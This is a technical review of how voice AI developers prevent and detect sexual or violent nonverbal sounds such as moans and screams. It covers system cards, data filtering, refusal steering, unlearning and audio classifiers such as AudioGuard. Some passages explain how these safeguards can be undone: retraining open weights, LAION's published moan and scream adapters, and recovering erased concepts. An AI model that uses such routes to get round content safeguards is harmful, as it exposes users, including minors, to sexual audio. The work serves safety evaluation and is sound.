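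Consent to cloning a voice determines who may use it, but doesn't cover every sound they might generate with it. An actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks has not necessarily agreed to moan. OpenAI's documents are also more specific about voices than about sounds. The company limited GPT-4o to approved voices and allowed Sora 2 to depict real people only if they had opted in. Part of the reason may be that impersonating a particular person is easier to define than an unacceptable moan, because the same moan can be acceptable in one conversation and not in another.

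OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-Live describes the most extensive safeguards of the group. The live checks cover both requests and replies, unlike the GPT-4o check on erotic speech, and the system can also display support resources as text. OpenAI designed the system to be on par with the protections for its text models and added some specifically for voice.

Those two aims could lead to different treatment of wordless sounds. Parity with text models might mean running the same classifiers on a transcript, which would miss a moan. Safeguards specific to voice might include a sound detector, or might be something unrelated, such as a spoken warning. OpenAI doesn't specify. Its internal and outside red teamers tested the model with these system-level checks switched off, and their early findings led the company to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card reports test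 scores for sexual content but doesn't mention moans, screams or any other nonverbal vocalization.

The next table compares the documents. "Sounds" means sexual or violent nonverbal vocalizations.

| Document | Names the sounds? | Restricts sexual or violent words? | What the check examines | Result for the sounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o card, August 2024 | Yes, as outside the safeguards (web version only) | Yes, erotic and violent speech | Transcript of the request | None |
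| OpenAI, Sora 2 card, September 2025 | No | Yes, both | Prompt, video frames, scene description and audio transcript | None separate from the video |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Yes, as forbidden | Yes, erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions | Describes no check | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card, March 2026 | No | Sexually explicit content, and some forms of violent content | Not stated | None |
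| Microsoft AI, MAI-Voice-1 card, April 2026 | No | Left to a code of conduct | Not stated | None |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Voice-2 card, June 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live card, July 2026 | No | Yes, at least sexual content | Inputs and outputs, but not stated whether as text or audio | None |

### When a card doesn't mention the sounds

A system card that doesn't mention moans or screams is weak evidence that the product has no safeguard against them. System cards are summaries that leave out many safeguards. A company may also withhold details of a detector to make it harder to evade. Google DeepMind's card refers readers elsewhere for the safeguards, so its brevity doesn't indicate how many there are.

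A broad rule can also cover a sound without naming it. If Google trained Gemini to avoid sexually explicit content and its human evaluators listened to the replies, they may well have marked a pornographic moan as a violation. The GPT-Live card introduces its list of red-teaming topics as a selection, so the absence of wordless sounds doesn't show that testers ignored them.

OpenAI says GPT-Live's checks cover "generated outputs", but this doesn't establish that they can detect a moan. OpenAI used similar language about GPT-4o's output while checking only a transcript of it. OpenAI also says its existing monitoring system lets it measure how common unsafe conversations are on GPT-Live. If that system reads transcripts, it could count a call in which the voice moaned as harmless.

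The GPT-4o footnote is different because it explicitly describes what the safeguards were designed to do. It shows a gap in the design as of August 2024, but OpenAI could have closed that gap later by adding a sound detector to the voice mode without revising the card.

Comparing OpenAI's documents reveals a gap between its rules and its public account of enforcing them. By October 2025 the company had a written rule against erotic and violent noises, but its most detailed public account of how it enforced such rules in live speech was still the 2024 card, which excluded those noises. The system described in the GPT-Live card may close this gap, but the card doesn't give enough detail to tell. Stating whether the checks analyze the sound itself would help settle the question considerably.

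### Products that allow the sounds

xAI offered these sounds as features of Grok 3's voice mode, and OpenAI has considered moving some way in the same direction. In the October 2025 Model Spec it reported that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first version appeared in May 2024. It was exploring ways to let people generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, both in ChatGPT and through its developer service, while continuing to forbid uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The passage doesn't separate writing from speech. It comes directly after the rule that includes erotic and violent noises, so the plan could in principle extend to voice, but OpenAI made no commitment that it would.

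Permitting the sounds for some adults makes the rule more complicated. A developer that forbids sexual moaning everywhere needs to recognize the sound and its context, but one that allows it for adults also needs a reliable estimate of the listener's age and a way to confirm that the listener wanted the sound. If the product can imitate real voices, the developer also needs the consent of the person imitated. OpenAI's rule against sexual deepfakes would presumably apply to a moan in someone else's voice as much as to a video.

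A system can apply different rules to different listeners by using one classifier with different thresholds, the scores above which it blocks content. OpenAI uses stricter thresholds in Sora 2 for users it believes may be under 18. A hypothetical voice product might score each sound from 0 to 1 for sexual content and block anything above 0.8 for adults and above 0.4 for teenagers. A gasp that scored 0.6 would reach an adult but not a teenager. The lower threshold would catch more sexual sounds, but it would also block more sobs and groans in stories suitable for teenagers.

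Microsoft's reliance on a code of conduct leaves more of the decision to the customer. Microsoft AI advertises MAI-Voice-1 for games, films, podcasts and audiobooks, and many of those need a convincing scream. A studio can judge better than a general filter whether a scream suits its scene, and it can listen to the recording before releasing it. Microsoft AI also advertises the model for voice assistants, where this arrangement is less suitable because the user is usually the first person to hear the reply.

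## Preventing the sounds before they are generated

Before a model speaks to a user, its developer can make restricted sounds less likely by choosing which recordings the model learns from, training it further on how to behave, and limiting what users can ask for. Researchers have hardly tested these measures on moans or screams, and most of the relevant evidence concerns laughter, speakers' voices or images.

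### Filtering the training data

A speech model learns to moan from recordings of people moaning, so an obvious first step is to remove those recordings. OpenAI filters GPT-Live's training data and uses safety classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of explicit material. It doesn't specify whether these classifiers work on the audio or on transcripts, and filtering by transcript alone would leave many moans in the data.

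*Coco-Nut*, a Japanese speech collection, is an early example of trying to find nonverbal sounds through their transcripts. Watanabe, Takamichi and colleagues (2023) cut audio from 1,523 online videos into 54,610 segments and transcribed them with Whisper. They wanted to remove screams because TTS systems didn't handle nonverbal sounds, not for safety reasons.

Watanabe and colleagues relied on transcribed screams being repetitive. If Whisper writes "aaaaaaa" and one part is hidden, the missing part is easy to predict. They used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to score how predictable each transcript was. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a score near zero means that BERT could predict the hidden parts almost every time. They removed segments that scored above −0.01, or a probability of about 99% if the score is an average per token. Most segments scored around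 −3, or about 5%.

Only about 0.05% of the segments exceeded the threshold, or roughly 27 if the figure applies to all 54,610. The videos may have contained few screams, but the filter could also have missed many. It works only if Whisper transcribes the sound as a run of similar syllables. If Whisper omits a moan or replaces it with an invented phrase such as "thanks for watching", the transcript looks like ordinary speech.

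The researchers also removed transcripts containing words from a dictionary of sexual terms, and their manual checks may have caught some sounds that the software missed. Checking by hand was practical for a final collection of about eight and a half hours, but it wouldn't be for one the size of Emilia, which has 101,000 hours.

Filtering recordings with a sound detector doesn't depend on speech recognition transcripts. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets and models, used a classifier this way to collect vocal sounds for training. According to its *Vocal-Burst LoRA Adapters (Gemini-Confirmed, 64 classes)*, LAION kept a clip only if the classifier's output matched the clip's label, which left 16,689 of 97,246 clips. A developer could use the same kind of classifier to discard clips that contain unwanted sounds, though it would miss any it can't recognize.

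False alarms do less damage when filtering training data than in a live product. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million training clips contain a restricted sound, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter would remove 9,000 of the restricted clips and about 100,000 harmless ones. Losing 1% of the training data is much less serious than interrupting 1% of live replies, so a developer can use a stricter threshold.

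But the harmless 1% would include a disproportionate share of sighs, sobs, laughs and heavy breathing, because a detector is most likely to mistake these for moans. A model needs all four of these sounds to learn natural speech.

Developers who try to prevent these sounds could also lose expressive ones like those of Dessa, a speech-to-speech model that the payments company Block previewed in October 2026. According to Block's *Dessa*, the company trained the model from scratch on human conversation, without text or a previously trained model. In the demonstrations, Dessa laughs mid-sentence, gasps at a surprise and sounds tearful with gratitude. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Block picked the demonstrations by hand, so they don't show how often Dessa makes such sounds or whether it makes unwelcome ones. If Dessa learned to gasp from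 its recordings, it could presumably learn to scream from any screams in them. Block doesn't describe how it filtered the recordings.

Filtering may also make a model worse at understanding the sounds its users make. Block argues that it is dangerous for a voice AI to continue a conversation without noticing that its user is in serious pain, and a model trained without groans might not recognize one. In principle, a developer could leave groans in the model's input audio during training but never reward the model for producing them. This would be easiest with recordings that keep the two speakers on separate tracks.

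### Training the model to behave

After a model has learned from a large body of recordings, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. OpenAI used this post-training to help keep GPT-4o to a set of voices it had created with voice actors, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. If all the examples are calm, the model will also tend to speak calmly and should be less likely to scream. But it may still be able to scream, even in an approved voice.

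Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Much of this training uses text, so its value for a voice product depends on whether the refusals carry over to speech.

Researchers may be able to do this by finding a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that makes it more likely to refuse, and strengthening it while the model runs. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model's activity on harmful and harmless spoken questions but did not find a useful direction this way, and concluded that the direction should come from text instead. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that directions taken from text also made models refuse unsafe images, although strengthening them further made some models refuse more safe images too.

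These results suggest that refusals learned in text can apply to other kinds of input. A model trained to refuse written requests for sexual sounds would therefore plausibly refuse spoken ones too. OpenAI interprets GPT-Live's results on artificial spoken prompts as a sign that safety training transfers when the risk is clear, but cautions that this may not hold in real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous.

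Refusals are much less certain to prevent a scream that nobody requested. A model refuses when something in the conversation looks harmful, and a question about download speeds doesn't. By the time the scream starts, the model is already answering. Refusal training in text contains no screams, so it doesn't directly train the model to avoid them.

The internal structure of speech models may add to the problem. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues studied CosyVoice3, an open TTS model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a laugh. About 47% of the features at layer 12 responded to both text and sound. At layer 20, only 4% did, and 74% responded mainly to sound. If conversational models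 are similar, the layers that shape a scream may have little connection to the concepts involved in refusing a request. That similarity is very uncertain, because the language model inside CosyVoice3 is small and doesn't hold conversations.

A more direct approach would be to generate replies to ordinary questions, find the ones that contain a groan or scream, and train the model to make those replies less likely. The sounds may be rare, which would make examples hard to collect. If 1 reply in 10,000 contained one, the developer would have to generate 100,000 replies to get about ten examples, and would need a detector or human listeners to find them.

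Direct training of this kind may be the only option for a model like Dessa, which has never learned from text and so has no written refusals to carry over. Block is offering a small group of safety researchers early access so they can look for risks it hasn't anticipated.

### Removing a sound from a trained model

A developer could also try to remove a trained model's ability to generate moans. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to remove a type of vocal sound from a speech model, and the closest work removes particular people's voices. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) trains TTS systems not to reproduce a particular speaker's voice, and *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) suppresses the voice while the model runs, without retraining the model.

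The 2026 method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the speaker's identity, then subtracts the part of the activity that lies along it. If *h* is the activity, written as a list of numbers, and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the result is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

The components at right angles to *v* don't change, so the words and delivery should stay the same. A developer could try the same calculation with a direction that represents moaning.

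Koriagin and colleagues similarly strengthened one feature in CosyVoice3 and raised the average probability of laughter in its speech, as scored by a separate model, from 1.5% to 79%. They tested this on ten texts in each of 40 voices. They didn't report weakening the feature, but they could shift features for speaking rate and the speaker's apparent gender in both directions, so suppressing a sound seems feasible.

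Finding the right feature for a moan could be harder. Koriagin and colleagues had Google's Gemini write a label for each feature, then checked the labels against new examples. Labels for sound features scored about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for text features. Weakening a feature that seemed to represent moaning might also flatten sighs or a voice strained by grief.

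*Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes unlearning in speech as a new field and cites experiments in which speech was significantly harder to unlearn than text. Research on image generators is further along, but even there, *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that supposedly erased concepts can still be recovered from a model's internal representations. The paper's own method cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.92 compared with the strongest alternative, but some attacks still succeeded. Incomplete removal might be good enough to prevent accidental moans in an assistant, but it would be much less useful against someone who has a copy of the model and wants to recover the sound.

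### Limiting what users can request

A TTS product that accepts style tags can restrict them to a fixed list that includes laughing, for instance, but not moaning. A list of permitted tags is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes tags the developer didn't think of.

A list of blocked terms doesn't work for systems that take directions in ordinary language, because there are too many ways to describe a sound. *Directing a speech model* (Schuhmann, 2026) explains that LAION's voice-acting model accepts written stage directions like those a director might give an actor. The developer of such a system would need a classifier that sorts directions by meaning.

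Controlling the request also gives only loose control over the audio. In LAION's tests without special training for vocal sounds, a sound written into the script occurred in only 23.6% of takes. Xue and colleagues found that speech generators can also mistakenly add material that isn't in the text. A permitted list therefore can't guarantee that customers never receive a moan, even if it stops them from requesting one.

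Voice cloning gives users another way to influence the sound. Microsoft AI lets approved customers of MAI-Voice-2 supply a reference clip of 5 to 60 seconds. A clip can convey the speaker's emotion as well as their identity, so a recording of a sobbing person might produce a tearful narrator. A developer could run a sound detector on each clip at upload, which is easier than checking live speech because nobody is waiting for a reply. Microsoft AI describes no such check. Customers can also choose from a library of licensed voices, which avoids the problem if the company has checked its own recordings.

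For conversational models, the main way to prevent unwanted sounds is the system instruction, text that the developer gives the model before the conversation starts. OpenAI advertises GPT-Live-1 to developers as better at following instructions and as giving them more control over how voice agents speak. A bank could tell its agent never to make sound effects, while a storytelling app could allow sobbing but not sexual sounds. The developer can change the instruction in minutes without retraining the model.

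An instruction should help most with sounds a model would otherwise make on purpose, for example to please a user or act out a scene. It is less likely to prevent malfunctions, such as the furious screech in the answer about download speeds.

### What happens when anyone can modify the model

A company can enforce tag lists and system instructions while it runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), other people can run the model without those controls. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) makes this point about image generators, whose users can remove the safety filters. Restrictions built into the weights are harder to remove, but further training can add sounds that the developer left out or suppressed.

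LAION has done this kind of training for individual vocal sounds. It started from OpenMOSS's general-purpose open TTS model, retrained it for voice acting, and then trained 77 adapters, one for each sound. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The smallest adapters have about 34 million trainable parameters, compared with 4.13 billion in the model they modify. LAION published 64 of the 77, including adapters for a pleasure moan, a pain moan, a scream and a shriek. The licence lets anyone use and modify them with attribution.

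To choose which adapters to publish, LAION had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate audio clips from 0 to 2 on how well they matched their descriptions. Gemini also rated real recordings and clips generated without an adapter, and none of the clips were labeled by source.

| Source of the clips | Average rating (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.87 |
| Model with an adapter | 1.76 |
| Model without an adapter | 0.41 |

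The AI judge gave the full 2.0 to the published adapters for both moans, the scream and the shriek, but it rated about three clips for each, which LAION's software had already picked as the best. LAION cautions that one AI judge is no substitute for a panel of people. Schuhmann (2026) reports in *The Voice-Acting Actor* that, as of September 9, 2026, the project had published 2,000 pairs of clips for people to compare but had collected no votes.

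LAION separately tested sounds in the middle of a sentence, which is closer to how they would occur in conversation. The requested sound occurred in 71.9% of takes with an adapter, about three times the rate without one. However, it blended less well with the surrounding speech, scoring 3.9 out of 10 compared with 6.0 without one. These are averages over many kinds of sound, so the rate for moans could be quite different.

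LAION trained its adapters for moans and screams on only 174 to 185 clips each. In the earlier example, the training-data filter missed 1,000 restricted clips, several times as many as LAION used for either sound. The comparison is imperfect because LAION trained each adapter on a single sound, whereas the 1,000 clips would be scattered among millions of others. Even so, a developer that filters its recordings thoroughly and then publishes the weights should expect that others can restore a missing sound with little data.

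Some limits of an open model are harder to overcome. LAION also tried to make its model express emotions more intensely. When Schuhmann asked for an emotion stronger than in at least 90% of the training clips, the model typically produced one stronger than in only about 34%. Four training methods barely narrowed the gap, which he attributes partly to the earlier stages of training. If a developer chooses restrained recordings, they might therefore have a lasting effect on how intense the model's speech sounds, even if other people can add a moan or a scream to it.

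LAION restricts one version of its six "explicitness" adapters, which give the voice a more adult manner. That version requires manual approval and confirmation that the user is over 18. But according to Schuhmann, LAION also offers these adapters publicly. Its page for the single-sound adapters, including the pleasure moan, doesn't mention an age check.

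## Detecting the sounds in the audio itself

Preventive measures should make moans and screams rarer, but some will still occur because users get around the restrictions or the model malfunctions. Developers have to check the audio to catch them, since the transcript may be empty. Published results suggest that small sound detectors recognize wordless sounds better than general audio-language models do. But few detectors have a label for moans, and nobody appears to have published a detector's recall for moans in generated speech.

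### From waveform to alarm

Digital audio is a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second in speech software. A detector first converts these readings into a form that makes different sounds easier to tell apart. The traditional form is a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Many detectors use a log-mel spectrogram, which groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch.

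Newer detectors usually pass the audio through an encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of speech or other sound. The encoder turns a clip into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar clips get similar embeddings. A much smaller network, the head, converts the embedding into scores. In LAION's *Vocal Burst Classifier V2*, the embedding has 768 numbers and the head has about 219,000 parameters, so a developer can retrain the head cheaply to add a sound. ("Vocal burst" is LAION's term for a nonverbal vocalization.)

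A multi-label detector gives each sound its own score from 0 to 1, so one clip can score 0.9 for screaming and 0.7 for sobbing. LAION's classifier instead produces scores that add up to 100% and picks the highest. In LAION's example, a contented sigh scored 40% for contented sigh, 25% for wistful sigh, 10% for exhausted groan and 4% for exasperated sigh. A product that only needed to recognize sighs could add the three sigh scores to get 69%.

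A detector flags audio when its score reaches a threshold. LAION's *Vocal Burst Locator* (2025) illustrates the trade-off in choosing that threshold. It estimates whether each 20-millisecond slice of audio contains a vocal burst of any kind, then joins neighbouring slices into events.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 62% | 89% |
| 0.65 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 95% | 55% |

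The right detection threshold depends on what happens after a sound is flagged. Borisov and colleagues set theirs at just 0.1 when they searched recordings for sounds such as laughs and groans, because people would check the results.

LAION's locator also discards events shorter than half a second by default, to avoid mistaking brief noises for vocal bursts. In a benchmark of 1,094 vocal and related sounds by Cao and colleagues, the median length was 0.40 seconds, so this default would discard more than half of them. LAION suggests a minimum of 0.2 seconds for gasps and coughs, though this causes more false alarms.

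A detector can also miss short sounds if it averages over a long window. The encoder in LAION's *Vocal Burst Detector*, a smaller model, extends every clip to 30 seconds and averages the result, so a 0.4-second gasp makes up about 1.3% of what it averages. This may not matter much, since LAION found that the embeddings of different sounds remained clearly distinct.

### What separates a moan from a sigh

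On a spectrogram, a moan looks like a stack of evenly spaced horizontal bands because the vocal cords vibrate regularly. A sigh is mostly exhaled breath, which looks like a diffuse haze that fades as the lungs empty. A gasp is also breath, but it is short, starts abruptly and is usually inhaled. A scream has bands like a moan but is much louder, higher and harsher, which should make it easier to recognize.

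The categories overlap when voice and breath mix. Many people voice the beginning of a sigh, and a quiet moan can trail off into breath. Panting after a run can have a very similar rhythm to panting during sex.

Some of the distinctions that matter most for moderation are barely acoustic. LAION's classifier has separate labels for a pleasure moan ("soft prolonged sound of enjoyment") and a pain moan ("low vocalization signaling discomfort"). A listener can hear softness, length and pitch but has to infer enjoyment or discomfort, and an actor can perform either. LAION puts both labels in one family, groans and moans, so a detector that only identifies the family can't separate them.

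Labels this fine are also hard to apply consistently. *Vocal-burst classifier head, retrained on Gemini-annotated segments*, another LAION release, compares two sets of labels for the same recordings. The two sets matched on the family for 64.8% of the sounds but on the exact label for only 19.0%.

### Early work on pornographic soundtracks

Research on detecting sexual sounds predates voice assistants that can make them. It was originally meant to help parental filters recognize pornographic videos, including dark or blurry ones that image classifiers struggle with. Lovenia, Lestari and Frieske used the soundtracks of 799 videos, 399 of them pornographic, in *What Did I Just Hear?* (2022). They cut the soundtracks into overlapping segments of 20 or 60 seconds and trained several small neural networks to classify them.

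The best network used log-mel spectrograms of 60-second segments and reached an F1 of 94.89%. The researchers also classified whole files by combining the results from their segments, and the best F1 was 92.02%. The file-level score is more informative because the files are evenly split between the two classes, while about three-quarters of the audio by length is pornographic.

Every segment had the same label as its video, so a minute of conversation, music or silence from a pornographic film counted as pornographic. The network could have learned to recognize such films by their background music or recording quality as well as by moans. The scores measure how well it recognized pornographic soundtracks, and its accuracy on individual moans could be much lower.

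The network misclassified 13 of the 160 test files. It missed pornographic videos with continuous background noise, and some with few sexual sounds and a lot of thunder or running water. It also wrongly flagged ticking clocks, clapping, sighs and heavy breathing after exercise. A voice assistant would rarely produce thunder, but its speech may well include sighs, and a storytelling app could easily voice a character who is out of breath.

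A minute is also too long for a voice assistant, whose replies may last only a few seconds. The same kind of network scored nearly as well on 20-second segments, with an F1 of 93.70%, but the researchers didn't test shorter segments.

### AudioGuard

The most relevant detector for voice products is AudioGuard, by researchers at the University of Illinois. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists sexual moans and human distress among the harmful sounds that text-based safeguards overlook. In the system, SoundGuard checks the sound while ContentGuard checks the words.

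SoundGuard is a multi-label detector with a small trained head on top of an existing encoder. Its labels for harmful sounds cover six groups:

- sexual sounds
- distress, including screams
- violence or struggle
- gunfire and explosions
- breaking and forced entry
- crashes

It also has a label for children's voices and more than 6,000 labels for the voices of public figures. That may explain why Kang and colleagues chose an encoder that other researchers had trained to recognize who is speaking. They also tried WavLM-Large, a larger general-purpose speech encoder. It did better on spoken clips but slightly worse on wordless ones, where its accuracy was 0.863, compared with 0.876 for the first encoder.

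ContentGuard transcribes the audio with Whisper large-v3 and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that Kang and colleagues trained to detect 15 kinds of unsafe content. Including transcripts with speech-recognition errors in the training data raised TextGuard's accuracy from 0.917 to 0.948. Whisper tends to produce text for wordless audio, which could still cause false alarms.

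AudioGuard then combines the two sets of scores with rules. A rule *r* applies when

*φᵣ*(*s*, *c*) = (*sₖ* ≥ *τₖ* for every *k* in *Sᵣ*) ∧ (*cⱼ* ≥ *τⱼ* for every *j* in *Cᵣ*)

is true. Here *s* and *c* are the lists of sound and content scores, *Sᵣ* and *Cᵣ* are the sounds and kinds of content that the rule mentions, each *τ* is a threshold, and ∧ means "and". The rule applies only if every score it mentions reaches its threshold. The developer decides whether each rule allows the audio, blocks it or sends it for review, and which rule takes priority.

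For example, a developer might block audio if it scores at least 0.5 for both sexual sounds and sexual content in the words. The table applies this rule to three invented replies and compares it with a rule that ignores the words and blocks audio with a sound score of at least 0.8.

| Reply | Sexual-sound score | Sexual-content score | Sound and words | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moan during an erotic story | 0.90 | 0.85 | Blocked | Blocked |
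| Groan in an answer about toothache | 0.60 | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Moan without words | 0.90 | 0.00 | Allowed | Blocked |

The combined rule handles the toothache correctly but can't catch a moan without words, because the transcript contains nothing for TextGuard to score. The developer therefore needs both rules, though the second would also block a groan of pain if SoundGuard scored it high enough for sexual sounds. AudioGuard scores one clip at a time, so a user's earlier mention of toothache would help only if the developer added it to the check.

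The rules are easy to change because a new threshold doesn't require retraining, but a very low or high threshold can make AudioGuard much less accurate. With every threshold at 0.5, its accuracy on wordless clips was 0.876. It barely changed at 0.3 or 0.7, but dropped to 0.532 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.9.

### How far to trust AudioGuard's results

Kang and colleagues also built the main test set, AudioSafetyBench. They collected the policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch, and used a language model to help extract the rules and sort them into risk categories. They gathered clips of wordless sounds from public sources and sound-effect libraries, and mixed some with speech. For the spoken risks, they generated speech, some of it in cloned voices. They also added harmless clips that could easily cause false alarms, such as sirens in films.

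The English part of the benchmark has 13,535 clips. Three people checked the clips, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous sounds, so a product would face harder cases than the benchmark contains.

The table shows the accuracy of six systems on wordless clips. Kang and colleagues report this accuracy in both their main results and an appendix about sound alone. The last column is the average time per clip across the tests.

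| System | Accuracy, main results | Accuracy, appendix | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.876 | 0.875 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.749 | 0.573 | 3.25 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.720 | 0.452 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.607 | 0.320 | 1.83 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.597 | 0.230 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.379 | 0.362 | 0.82 |

The two accuracy columns should match, because the main results score wordless clips on the sound label alone, while other clips also need the right content label. But Gemini 3 is 18 points lower in the appendix, and GPT-Audio is 27 points lower. Kang and colleagues also give AudioGuard's sound accuracy on these clips as 0.815 in their discussion, not 0.875.

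Another result is impossible under the stated definition. On a set of clips that the researchers made with ElevenLabs' speech generator, AudioGuard got the sound label right 79.0% of the time, but got both the sound and content labels right 89.0% of the time. On ordinary spoken clips, all six systems have the same accuracy for both labels together as for the sound label alone. That would require every clip with a correct sound label to have a correct content label too, which is very unlikely because Audio Flamingo 3 got the content right on only 52% of these clips. A copying error between the tables would explain the match.

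AudioGuard leads on wordless clips whichever figures are right. Even if its accuracy is 0.815 and Gemini 3's is 0.749, it is about 7 points ahead. But the comparison was unfair to the general models. They were instructed to identify the speaker and classify the content, with no mention of sound events. A model might still have classified a moan as sexual, but there was no obvious category for a car crash. With better instructions, Gemini 3 might have closed some of the gap.

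Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard was the most accurate system for every type of wordless sound, including sexual moans and human distress. But they show these results only in a chart, without exact figures, and don't separate missed sounds from false alarms. A detector with an accuracy of 0.876 could be missing many moans or flagging many harmless sighs.

The benchmark can't show how common these sounds are either. To make the test difficult, Kang and colleagues kept only the unsafe clips that text moderation had failed to flag from their transcripts, so the clips can't show what share of harmful audio a text check would miss. The wordless clips also came from sound libraries, so they don't show how often a voice model produces such sounds.

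### Commercial and open detectors

Some cloud companies sell moan detection to platforms that host uploaded audio and live streams. Tencent Cloud's *Data Types*, a technical documentation page from November 2024, describes a moan detector that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100, start and end times, and a suggestion to block, review or pass the audio. It reports these results separately from anything it finds in the transcript. Alibaba Cloud includes moaning detection in its Voice Moderation 2.0 service, which costs $9 per 1,000 minutes. Neither company's documentation gives an accuracy figure.

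According to AWS's *Detecting toxic speech*, Amazon's cloud service uses tone and pitch along with the words to classify speech into seven categories, including threats and sexual harassment. It has no category for wordless sounds.

The gaming platform Roblox has published version 3 of the classifier it developed for its voice chat. The model works directly on the audio in 30 languages, and Roblox trained it on 300,000 hours of voice chat. It gives separate scores for eight kinds of violation:

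- asking for personal information
- discrimination
- harassment
- sexual content
- illegal or regulated content
- dating and romantic content
- profanity
- disruptive audio

Under the Roblox classifier's labels, a moan could count as sexual content and a scream as disruptive audio. But Roblox left disruptive audio out of its evaluation and doesn't publish separate results for the other labels. The published figures measure whether the classifier detected abuse of any kind, most of which was probably spoken. With thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate in each language, recall ranged from 29.5% in Czech to 75.2% in Polish. In English, recall was 67.9% and precision was 68.5%.

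The precision figures depend heavily on the share of abusive phrases in each test set. Given the recall and false-positive rate, a precision of 68.5% implies that about 3% of the English phrases were abusive. The same calculation gives about 20% for Polish, which largely explains its higher precision of 94.9%. Moans are probably far rarer than that in an assistant's replies, so precision would be much lower.

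LAION discloses the most about which individual sounds its detectors recognize. Its V2 classifier recognizes 77 kinds of vocal burst, including both kinds of moan, two kinds of gasp, a scream and a shriek. It chose the right label for 58.1% of 1,940 test clips, and for 70.4% of those with only one kind of sound. However, LAION doesn't report how often the classifier recognized moans. The classifier also seems to overuse a few labels. When LAION ran it on 72,500 synthetic clips, it labeled 16,694 of them contented sighs.

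LAION's later model, *vocal-burst-detector-x2*, is more accurate but detects only 16 types of sound, not including moans. LAION included only sounds with at least 100 examples in both its recorded and its synthetic data. The next table compares the detectors on the sounds this report covers.

| Detector | Closest labels | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | Moan | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Moaning | None |
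| Roblox v3 | Sexual content, disruptive audio | 67.9% recall for abuse in English, excluding disruptive audio |
| SoundGuard | Sexual sounds, distress | 0.875 or 0.815 accuracy on wordless clips |
| LAION V2 | Pleasure moan, pain moan, scream, shriek | 58.1% accuracy over all sounds |
| LAION x2 | Scream, groans, panting | 59.5% recall for recorded screams, 96.3% for synthetic ones |

### Recorded people and synthetic voices

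Detectors usually learn from recordings of people, but those in a voice product have to work on generated audio. LAION compared the two by training versions of its newer detector on either recorded speech or speech from a TTS system called DramaBox, then testing each version on both. The third column shows how accurately they detected whether a clip contained a vocal burst, and the fourth shows how often they chose the right label. Guessing would give the right label 5.9% of the time.

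| Trained on | Tested on | Burst or no burst | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 97.6% | 43.4% |
| Recorded | Synthetic | 92.8% | 34.2% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 97.4% | 50.4% |

A detector trained on recordings of people still detects most synthetic sounds, but its error rate triples from 2.4% to 7.2%, and it is worse at classifying them. A larger encoder narrowed the gap in classification, with 45.6% correct on recorded sounds and 40.6% on synthetic ones. Training on synthetic audio worked even better, so it makes sense for developers to include their own model's output in the detector's training data.

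LAION trained the best version of the detector on both kinds of audio, and its errors show which sounds are easiest to confuse. The table gives its recall for the exact label, with recall for the right family in brackets. The confusions are from the synthetic clips.

| Sound | Recorded | Synthetic | Most common confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scream | 59.5% (59.5%) | 96.3% (96.3%) | Breathy giggle |
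| Panting | 64.7% (88.2%) | 46.2% (57.7%) | Chuckle |
| Heavy breathing | 12.0% (64.0%) | 28.0% (92.0%) | Panting |
| Exhausted groan | 48.4% (87.1%) | 32.0% (76.0%) | Frustrated groan |
| Frustrated groan | 59.4% (81.2%) | 65.4% (65.4%) | Yawn |
| Exasperated sigh | 22.6% (34.0%) | 38.1% (59.5%) | Relief sigh |

Many of these mistakes would be harmless in content moderation, since a safety team rarely needs to know whether a character groaned from exhaustion or frustration. Missing 40% of recorded screams is more serious, although the test contained only 37 recorded screams. The near-perfect result for synthetic screams comes from 27 clips made by a single generator, so screams from another model could be harder to detect.

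The labels are also in doubt. Google's Gemini wrote the ones for the newer detector, and no person has checked them, so the scores measure agreement with Gemini. LAION's V2 classifier did much worse on an older dataset. LAION's *Synthetic vocal bursts* reports a test on 264 clean clips in which the classifier matched the dataset's own label only 3.4% of the time and the right family 34.1% of the time. Either the classifier or the dataset's labels must often be wrong, and only human listeners could determine which.

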